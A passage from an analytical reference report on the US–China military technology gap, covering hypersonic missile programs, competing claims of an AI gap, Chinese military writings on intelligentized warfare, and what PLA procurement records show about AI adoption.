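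ARRW's future was less certain. The Arms Control Association's *China Showcases Hypersonic Weapon Near Taiwan, U.S. Tests* reports that in July 2022 Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's top acquisition official, said that even if the missile worked, it would have to be the right addition to the service's other weapons. The Air Force still began buying it in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop. ARRW is probably the cheaper choice, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a missile like it would cost $14.9 million and a comparable Army missile almost three times as much, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

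The Army has received more than $12 billion for the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile since 2018, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to deploy first operational Dark Eagle hypersonic missile* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in July 2026 that the Pentagon planned to invest at least $50 billion in the Navy's version and related programs, a total that includes Dark Eagle and Virginia-class submarines.

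Funding has not fixed the production bottleneck. Breaking Defense (2026) reported from the same audit that Lockheed Martin can build at most six or seven of the Navy's missiles a year, against a goal of 12. One Dark Eagle battery carries eight. The Army's second battery is at least six months late because of what the auditors called "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The United States therefore entered the last weeks of 2026 with one battery by its own count and few missiles to follow, having only slightly narrowed the lead China had in 2021.

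### Missile defense and the forecast for 2035

Officials also used gliders to argue for defenses. Before the Chinese test, the head of the Missile Defense Agency told senators that gliders were so dim that a new set of satellites was needed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, and his order listed hypersonic missiles as a threat along with ballistic and cruise missiles. The argument for some of this is sound, since existing interceptors cannot reliably stop a glider and ground radars detect it late. But if China builds gliders to get past American defenses, a larger shield gives it a reason to build more.

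The latest figure in this debate is a forecast from the March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. According to Army Recognition, American intelligence agencies projected that the number of missiles able to strike US territory would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The total covers countries including China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. It combines intercontinental missiles, glide vehicles and cruise missiles, so a conventionally armed cruise missile counts as much as an intercontinental missile with several nuclear warheads. Army Recognition names China as the main driver of the increase but does not divide the total by country or type. Some of the missiles in its article, such as China's DF-17 and a Pakistani missile with a range of 2,750 kilometres, could not reach the American mainland from their own countries' territory.

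The figure does not measure a hypersonic gap with China, because it leaves out American missiles and describes arsenals that do not yet exist. To get from 3,000 to 16,000 in nine years, the five countries and any others in the count would have to add about 1,400 missiles a year, or increase their combined stock by about 20 percent annually. At 20 percent annual growth, they would have about 5,200 by 2029. A much lower count in that year's assessment would be an early sign that the forecast was too high, unless the agencies expect most of the production to come later.

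## What has been claimed about a US–China military AI gap since 2017?

The main official American assessments since 2017 put the United States ahead of China in AI, but warn that the lead is shrinking or that China intends to take it. Politicians, headline writers and one well-known former official have gone further and said that America is losing the race or has already lost it. Most of these statements are about AI in general, although people often quote them as if they compared the two countries' armed forces.

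### Warnings from 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leader in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, predicted at a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Schmidt cited the Chinese plan, which sets goals for the same three years, but he treated the government's targets as a forecast. His prediction was also about industries, not weapons.

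The same month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, an early study of what Chinese military writers hoped to do with AI. The title comes from an idea among them that combat might one day move too fast for human commanders to follow. Kania argued that China was no longer technologically inferior to the United States in AI and might overtake it. She also cautioned that the PLA's work was at an early stage, that her evidence came from open sources, and that the PLA might struggle to recruit and train people who could use such systems.

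The trade press was less careful. Shephard Media's *China’s AI revolution threatens US* described the study as being about a Chinese AI superpower "that could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". The Chinese plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, a far more limited goal than destroying a rival's armed forces.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change. They also repeated a warning from senior military leaders that the United States would lose its military-technical superiority if those trends continued. The commissioners thought China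 was already a peer in some areas and ahead in some applications, but they mainly warned about the future. Their recommendations included spending $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research by 2026.

Seven months later Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, predicted defeat without conditions. He told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years", then added that "it is already over in my opinion". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since the first is a forecast for the late 2030s and the second describes 2021. He blamed slow bureaucracy, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long debates about AI ethics. His complaints about American military software deserve weight because his job gave him a close view of it, but he had no comparable view of Chinese systems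 from that job.

### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon sends Congress a report on the Chinese military every year. In the December 2024 edition, officials wrote that China's air force was "quickly approaching US standards" in some areas, and FlightGlobal listed the production and fielding of drones among them. The AI claim that drew attention a year later was about civilian software rather than military equipment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) said that Chinese companies and universities had made progress in 2024 on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and that this had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models.

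Pentagon officials thought that such models could help the PLA write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda. They also described military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development, as giving the PLA "an opportunity" to build recent advances into its systems, which is a weaker claim than saying it had already done so. In the same chapter, they wrote that the PLA was still developing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI supports or automates sensing, decisions and weapons. They added that through 2024 China was behind the West in the most advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train large AI models.

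Three months later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) referred to "the leading position of the U.S." in AI and called China "the most capable competitor", which "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". It noted that armies had already used AI to influence targeting in recent wars, but did not say whether American or Chinese forces were better at it. In 2025, the intelligence agencies had similarly written that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States by 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*.

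One clause in the prepared remarks of Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, for the 2026 hearings could easily be misread as a prediction that China would overtake the United States in AI. The remarks, published in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), include the words "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", followed by a warning that widespread use of AI carries risks. The sentence makes more sense with "does not", so a word may be missing. Gabbard left the clause out when she addressed the House a day later (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

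The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on November 18, 2026. It contains stronger evidence of military use than the March assessment. According to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, an article by Syria's state news agency, SANA, the commissioners reported that PLA exercises that year had included AI for recognising targets and allocating fire, as well as decision-support systems for commanders. They also pointed to new drone swarms China had displayed.

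Yet the same commissioners described China as dependent on the United States. Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026) reported from the document that the PLA wants chips from the American company Nvidia because Chinese ones are inferior. SANA adds that China still has problems making the most advanced processors, memory and chip-making equipment, and that Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied, real-world data as an obstacle to better drones.

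### How the wording changes

Within days, news coverage had changed the meaning of the Pentagon's sentence about language models. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) said Beijing had been "catching up" in a race for generative AI, which is a fair summary except that the Pentagon's sentence did not mention a race. Another news site ran the story as *Pentagon Report Warns China Closing Gap in AI Military Capabilities*. This headline turned a gap between civilian products into a gap between armed forces, although the article quoted the original sentence in its second paragraph.

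An article on the March assessment in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, accepted that American models were a few months ahead but called this lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. It argued that the "real gap" is that China can put its technology companies to work for its military at once, while the United States needs new laws to do the same. The argument about slow adoption may be right, but the intelligence agencies did not make it in their discussion of AI. The article also cited a ranking that puts the United States 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 percent, but conceded that the figure describes the civilian economy.

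The conditions in officials' warnings are especially easy to lose in reporting. In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart that if the United States did not lead in AI, its military and economic superiority would be at risk. Russia's state news agency headlined its story, in translation, "China may overtake the US in the AI technology race, the Pentagon said" (RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026)). The agency quoted him in Russian translation, so his English wording may have differed slightly, but the quotation describes what would follow from losing the lead and does not estimate how likely that is.

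Others that year were blunter about what defeat would mean. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told another Breitbart event in March that if the Chinese won the AI race "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks on AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* reported a warning from the National Security Agency's second-ranking official about China "in every domain". But an alarming Bloomberg headline from August, which the Hoover Institution included in a list of news about China, still matched the official picture of an American lead, which it described as "rapidly narrowing".

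In November two House committees published a report on the PLA's use of commercial AI. The news article *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) opens by saying that the Chinese military "is actively using" models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. However, the procurement records it describes show only that the military "sought" servers able to run these models, and it may never have received them. The committees may have had better evidence that the military is using the models.

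### The claims side by side

The table applies the four kinds of gap from the start of this reference: technology, fielded numbers, rate of progress and ambition.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Kind of gap | Evidence offered | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2017 | Eric Schmidt | China will "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 | Ambition, presented as a forecast | Dates in China's plan | Chaired Alphabet and a Pentagon advisory board |
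| Nov. 2017 | Elsa Kania | China is no longer inferior in AI and may overtake the United States | Technology and rate of progress | Chinese military and official writings | Her think tank takes money from defense companies |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" | Rate of progress | Chinese plans and research; military leaders' warnings | Several members worked for companies that sell AI |
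| Oct. 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan | "It is already over in my opinion" | Unspecified | His experience in the Pentagon | Was returning to private business |
| Dec. 2025 | U.S. Department of Defense | Chinese developers "narrowed the performance gap" in language models | Rate of progress | Civilian models released in 2024 | Uses the Chinese threat to justify its budget |
| March 2026 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" | Ambition | China's talent, data, funding and partnerships | Agencies take the blame for threats they miss |
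| Aug. 2026 | Emil Michael | Losing the lead in AI would endanger American superiority (paraphrase) | None; a conditional warning | None in the quoted remarks | Runs Pentagon technology programs |
| Nov. 2026 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | China seeks "the most advanced semiconductors that underpin its intelligentization drive" | Technology, with China behind in chips | Procurement documents | Congress created it to look for risks in dealings with China |

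None of these claims gives the number of AI systems that regular units in either country have. That makes them hard to disprove, because there is no figure to check against a later count.

### Officials and analysts who disagreed

Some specialists disputed the alarm from the beginning. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, estimated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that China's overall AI capability was about half of America's. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones and relied heavily on foreign research. The Pentagon's 2025 finding suggests that this lag later shrank.

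Kyle Chan (2026), an analyst at the Brookings Institution, questioned the idea of a single race. He told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI widely across the economy and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. If he is right, China could fall behind in the most advanced models and still reach its own goal.

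The clearest official statement of an American lead came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May 2026. He said Washington could hold useful talks with Beijing on AI "because we are in the lead", The Cipher Brief reports. The same article quotes Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, who said the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest" because China has models that it has not released.

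### Who gains from the claims

The people who warn about China are often the ones who would sell the technology to counter it. The National Security Commission on AI included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. In December 2025 the Reagan National Defense Forum held a panel on gaining an AI advantage over China. According to the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), the panel included Michael, the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific, and the heads of the software company C3 AI, the investment firm 8VC and the contractor Booz Allen. Around that time, GovCIO quoted Michael as saying that when the Chinese make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down". Fortune (2026) reported that technology executives and lawmakers at the Hill and Valley Forum in March agreed that the AI race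 had become an existential battle.

In 2023 Chaillan founded Ask Sage, a company that sells AI tools to government agencies. His warnings since then could help his business, but he made his 2021 statement before the company existed.

People can also have an interest in offering reassurance. Bessent was defending talks with China, which are easier to justify from a position of strength. The Pentagon's 2025 report, written by people who worked for President Trump's administration, opens by praising relations with Beijing as stronger under him than they had been in many years. A company may even gain by predicting an American defeat while asking for looser restrictions on China. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips there when Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. He soon softened this to China being "nanoseconds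 behind".

The Pentagon has good budgetary reasons to stress Chinese strength. Those reasons don't make its claims false, but they make its admission that the PLA was still working out its doctrine for AI more persuasive than the same remark from a critic of defense spending.

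## What do Chinese strategy documents and military writings say about capability?

Chinese plans and military writings are good evidence of what China's leaders want and what its officers worry about, but poor evidence of what Chinese units have. American warnings about a gap often rest on the plans, as Eric Schmidt's 2017 prediction did. People who quote the plans tend to leave out the complaints that Chinese officers and engineers have published about missing data, weak sensors and software they don't trust.

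### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization equips a military with machines such as tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization connects them with computers and networks so that commanders can share information and guide precise strikes. Intelligentization adds AI, and the writers expect it to lead to "intelligentized warfare". *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) describes the battlefield these writers imagine as dominated by AI and autonomy. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) says they also expect officers and machines to make decisions together, each compensating for the other's weaknesses.

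It is unclear what the PLA itself means by the term. Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. Bresnick (2024) wrote in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that the definitions in use were "purposefully vague".

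Other official slogans are defined just as loosely. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* notes that a 2015 newspaper article defined "new quality combat forces" as combat capability based on information systems, while a 2024 article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, tied the phrase to emerging technologies. Two Chinese authors may therefore use the same term to mean different things.

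### State plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an AI plan covering the whole economy. Its goals for 2030 included world leadership in AI and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Military-civil fusion is one of the plan's six main tasks and takes up a single paragraph. The State Council also admitted that China trailed developed countries overall and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

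Two years later, China's State Council Information Office published a defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). It described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and said that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The government had reason to sound modest, because it wrote the paper partly to reassure foreigners and used the PLA's weakness to argue for more investment.

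China's Five-Year Plans matter more because ministries, provinces and state companies have to act on them. Officials began preliminary research for the latest, the 15th, in March 2024, and it was approved in March 2026, according to FPRI (2026), a Philadelphia think tank. The defense chapters are still very general. In the 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, the government told the military to speed up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", and repeated this almost word for word in the 15th.

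Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the defense chapters of the last three five-year plans. The newest adds language on unmanned and intelligent warfare and on data, but much of the rest repeats earlier plans, which Tang takes as a sign that earlier policies fell short. Repetition alone is weak evidence of failure, since officials who draft plans tend to keep standing phrases. Tang's evidence on civilian companies is stronger. PLA Daily warned in 2019 that their entry into military work was slow or stalling in some regions. In 2025 officials were still trying to improve the certification process, and in 2026 the government promised "green channels" to get civilian technology past the obstacles. So the Pentagon could be right that military-civil fusion gives the PLA an opportunity, even if the PLA often misses it.

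The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice" and recommends also reading what officers and engineers write.

### Doctrine, textbooks and the military press

PLA doctrine starts with the Communist Party's theory of war. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, then turns that theory into strategy and guiding principles, according to The Strategist's *China military watch*. A Commission text shows what the PLA has decided to do, but not whether it can do it.

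Textbooks carry less authority. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war in the 2020 edition of its *Science of Military Strategy*, and calls this a decisive turn in doctrine. The book is good evidence of what senior officers learn, but it isn't an order, and Bresnick found no official guidance on the concept as of 2024.

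PLA Daily also publishes theoretical articles by individual authors. In September 2025 it published one by Wang Ronghui on "dissipative warfare", the idea of winning by creating disorder in an enemy's systems while keeping one's own in order. The PLA may adopt the idea to some degree, as Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* predicts it probably will, but for now it is one writer's proposal.

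Chinese military writing may become more official. New PLA regulations on military theory, covering content and publication procedures, took effect in March 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*. Closer supervision would make published theory a better guide to what the leadership thinks, but it could also make authors less willing to complain.

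### What Chinese experts complained about from 2020 to 2022

Bresnick's CSET study is the most detailed public record of those complaints. He searched a large Chinese database of academic journals for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with words for weapons, deterrence and strategic stability. After removing irrelevant results, he read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI and related technologies.

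People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Of the remaining 11, eight list no affiliation. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies, so few came from outsiders writing in obscure places.

The authors had high hopes for AI and thought it might let China overtake the United States. But they also described many problems.

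- **Data.** Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and several authors doubted that exercises could replace combat data.
- **Sensors.** The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others thought underwater sensors too weak, or complained about how hard it was to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters.
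- **Communications.** Links were often too slow or too narrow to send data from a drone to a processing centre in real time. Enemy jamming would make this worse, and long-range links under water are close to impossible.
- **Testing.** The PLA lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and a drone that works alone may still fail in a swarm.
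- **Trust in AI.** Authors worried that operators could not explain, predict or fully control AI systems, and that an enemy could fool them with altered inputs. Some feared that a mistake could start or escalate a war.

Bresnick acknowledges that many of these problems affect every military. The problems most specific to China are its lack of combat data, poor sensors, and weak standards and testing.

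The study's limits could bias its findings in either direction. Authors outside the PLA may not know about its best systems, and officers who do know can't write about them, so the articles may make China look weaker than it was. Self-censorship and state censorship probably have the opposite effect, because criticizing the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick tried to correct for this by counting recommendations as evidence of weakness, so if an author called for better data links, he inferred that the existing ones were inadequate. This is reasonable where open criticism is risky, but engineers everywhere end papers by asking for more research, so a recommendation may not indicate a weakness. Some authors also had something to gain. The sensor executive, for example, wanted the government to fund companies in his field.

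Bresnick searched for articles about deterrence and strategic stability, so he was likely to find writers who think about accidents and escalation, and less likely to find, for example, logistics officers who are satisfied with new software. He also left out complaints about staffing and about how the PLA plans to fight, so his list of obstacles is incomplete.

The articles' main limitation is their age. Most predate the American chip controls of October 2022, and almost all predate the spread of large language models, so they can't show which problems the PLA had solved by 2026.

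### Newer studies of PLA writings

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in the Japanese army, examined about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's own newspaper. He found that the writers still expected AI to change how armies watch the battlefield, make decisions, use unmanned weapons and influence people's minds. They also still warned about bad data, malfunctions and loss of human control, so these worries were not limited to specialist journals.

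More recent work suggests that the PLA's main problem is now integrating AI with its other systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, concludes that PLA writers see integration as the key to intelligentization. It also finds that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognise that integration will be hard and may create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

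*What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, is more critical, arguing that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience. This may hide deeper problems in training and in getting the services to fight together. If so, confident PLA articles about AI commanders may reflect doubts about the PLA's own officers. None of these studies measures how much AI the PLA has fielded.

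### From a sentence in a plan to a working system

In the military paragraph of the 2017 plan, the State Council called for AI to become "a strong support to command and decision-making". A reader could easily take this to mean that Chinese commanders now have AI advisers. Before the sentence could count as evidence of a fielded decision-support system, all of the following would have to be true:

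1. Some part of the PLA turned the aim into a specific requirement and paid for it.
2. A developer built software that worked on real military data, including the kind that the Dalian authors said was still on paper.
3. The PLA tested the software under something like combat conditions, with jammed links and false reports, and it passed.
4. The PLA took delivery. A procurement notice doesn't show this, because it only invites bids.
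5. Regular units received the system and trained with it.

The plan makes the first step more likely but is not evidence of the other four. The commission that advises Congress on China has found that PLA exercises have included decision-support systems for commanders. This is much stronger evidence than the 2017 sentence because it concerns the last step, although it does not show how many units have such systems or how well they work.

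A PLA institution tested drone swarms in January 2026, and state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The test suggests that a working system exists, but it doesn't show that regular units have it or that it can survive jamming. State television is also unlikely to have shown a failure.

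### Common misreadings

Foreign readers sometimes give a single author the authority of the whole PLA. In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's emphasis on advanced air war. The report was an article by a military author, Chai Shan, which the PLA's newspaper had published publicly the previous September. The US Air Force think tank that translated it thought it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", and the newspaper's editors wouldn't print a direct challenge to Party policy. But publication shows only that Chai's opinion was acceptable, not that the PLA had decided to act on it.

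Another mistake is to read a Chinese description of American weapons as a description of Chinese ones. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that, during the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran, PLA Daily published a commentary on how American and Israeli AI supported every stage of operations, from intelligence analysis to damage assessment. The commentator wanted the PLA to catch up, but someone who saw only a translated paragraph could think the AI was Chinese. This risk is common because one of the seven categories in Bresnick's collection consists of articles about how other militaries, mostly the American one, developed particular AI systems.

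Translation can change a claim as well. DigiChina's translators wrote that the State Council wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives the goal as "one of the major" centres. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to show which is meant. Both translations are defensible, although a state newspaper writing for foreigners may prefer the milder one. "The dominant global player", the wording in the European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions*, is harder to defend.

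The same translation of the 2017 plan contains an error that is easier to spot. It says AI should also support "military deduction", which is probably a literal rendering of a term for wargaming or simulation, but readers could take it to mean a machine that reasons about war.

### When ambition is informative

The best objection to this caution is that China has often done what it said it would do. In the early 2000s its leaders wanted the country to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015, and it got there about five years early. The Chinese navy now has more warships than the American one. Chinese strategists also wrote about hitting ships and bases at long range for years before the PLA fielded the missiles to do it, so dismissing those writings as propaganda would have been a serious mistake.

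Plans can also help bring about what they describe. The European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, notes that a State Council plan doesn't guarantee success but tends to mobilize local governments and private firms quickly. Tang points out that the PLA made substantial progress over the past decade even though its plans were never fully carried out. He thinks the next few years could bring a larger jump because the government has now backed its aims with binding regulations.

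Shipbuilding was easier to predict, however. The technology already existed, foreign customers helped pay for the shipyards, and anyone with satellite pictures could count the hulls. Some military AI systems may never work as their advocates hope, and satellite pictures don't show software.

A stated aim deserves more weight when it comes with money, rules and a target that outsiders can check. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's AI plan through 2020 included some concrete metrics, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The Five-Year Plans have no comparable figure for intelligentized forces, so they are mainly useful to foreign analysts for showing where to look. The new language on unmanned forces and data in the 15th plan is a good reason to check what the PLA buys in those areas and whether its regular units train with it.

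## What do Chinese military procurement records show about AI adoption?

Chinese procurement records show that the PLA wants AI for many tasks and has awarded thousands of mostly small contracts for AI-related goods and services. They rarely show whether a supplier delivered something that works, and even less often whether regular units use it. Much of the public evidence comes from three studies by CSET, a Georgetown research center, based on notices that the PLA and Chinese defense companies published.

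### From request to use

A military usually starts a purchase by publishing a request for proposal (RFP), which describes what it wants and invites bids. It then picks a supplier and announces the award. After the supplier delivers the product, the buyer tests it and decides whether to accept it. Regular units can train with it and use it only after the buyer accepts it. A project can fail at any of these stages.

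| Stage | Evidence outsiders might find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request | RFP | Whether the PLA signed a contract |
| Award | Notice naming the winner, often with a price | Whether the supplier delivered |
| Delivery | Company accounts, photographs | Whether the product works |
| Acceptance | Test reports, final payments | Whether regular units received it |
| Fielding | Reports of training and exercises | How widely units have it and how it would perform in war |
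| Use | Sightings, records of operations | How much the AI contributed |

The CSET studies cover the first two rows. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) treats requests as a sign of demand and awards as a sign of supply "and, ultimately, capability", because an award covers something the PLA wanted and "ostensibly received". This assumption is reasonable for off-the-shelf goods such as cameras, but weaker for software that nobody has written yet. The study's collection includes 2,845 notices that changed or annulled earlier announcements, so some purchases did not go ahead as planned.

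### Contracts from 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020. About a quarter were labeled confidential or secret, which limited what the researchers could learn from them. The rest included 18,354 public contracts for equipment and supplies ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

To find the AI contracts, the researchers searched the titles for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They discarded 180 of the 523 results, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the 18,354 public contracts. The PLA's own service branches had awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354, and most of the others came from state-owned defense companies and military research institutes. About one in 20 of the service branches' contracts was related to AI.

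The contracts were small, averaging $240,000 among the 205 of 343 that listed a price. Prices ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data. Intelligent or autonomous vehicles accounted for 121 contracts, intelligence and surveillance for 63, and maintenance and logistics for 38. The researchers often couldn't tell whether an "intelligent" drone could fly itself or needed a remote pilot.

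From these records, the 2021 CSET report *Harnessed Lightning* estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is about 1.9 percent of the $86 billion it estimates the PLA spends on equipment, so the report appears to treat AI's share of contracts as its share of spending. The two shares can differ widely, because a contract for a warship counts the same as one for an alarm system. The report calls its figure a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. Actual spending may be higher, but this method does not guarantee that it is.

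In its summary of the study, CSET called Chinese investment "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The comparison depends on what counts as AI. The authors cite estimates that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. More than a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, so it is fairer to include both American figures. That brings the American total to $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, compared with the $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion the authors suggest for China.

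The summary also said that the PLA had made "extraordinary progress" in buying AI "for combat and support functions". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentioned the progress and combat functions in its headline but not the support functions. The progress was in procurement, and the study did not test how well any of the products worked.

### Who won the contracts in 2023 and 2024

CSET's second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examines the suppliers and is the best public evidence on how military-civil fusion works in practice. It covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. It identifies 3,789 organisations that bid for this work and 1,560 that won at least one contract, and it analyses the 338 that won two or more.

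The researchers sorted these 338 vendors into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership. Nontraditional vendors were the largest group, with 243 firms, two thirds of them founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies won larger ones, averaging about $747,000 each, compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors. State-owned companies received about 63 percent of the money that went to the 338, and nontraditional vendors received 26 percent.

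Some of the nontraditional vendors are close to the state. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts for products including a translation system and decision-support software. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that has worked on police surveillance, and iFlytek executives reportedly later owned it. McFaul and colleagues say many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

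Civilian universities also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and East China Normal University, which an Australian database of Chinese defense research rates as low risk, won five. The contract titles suggest that many were for early-stage work. Beijing University of Technology, for example, won one for a "proof-of-concept prototype" of navigation hardware for swarms.

Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016 outside the traditional state sector, sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that the force has flown on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company that is not state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete military system. However, Tengden's founder had held a senior post at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested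 in the company. The missions show that the PLA uses the drone, but not how much of its flying or targeting relies on AI.

The number of AI-related awards appears to be rising. The researchers counted 1,039 from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (the study reports 16 percent). They left out the first four months of each year because their data was missing contracts from early 2023. The total value of the awards rose more slowly, by 12.5 percent.

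The number of AI-related notices and its trend over time both depend on a broad definition. The researchers counted any non-medical purchase that "may involve" AI, hardware that could run it, or the collection and labelling of data. They searched project titles for keywords including "data", "server", "simulation" and "analysis", had a language model check each notice, and settled disagreements by hand. This method helps catch AI projects with vague titles, but it also includes virtual reality trainers and ordinary data systems, so the 2,857 notices are not a count of AI systems or AI weapons.

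The 2,090 contract notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 per contract, close to the 2020 average. The two studies used different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the PLA had moved from small trials to large orders, at least in its public purchases.

### What the PLA asked for

In the third study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined requests for proposals (RFPs) instead of contract awards. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 and reviewed a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were relatively small, and many deadlines were only three to six months after contract signing.

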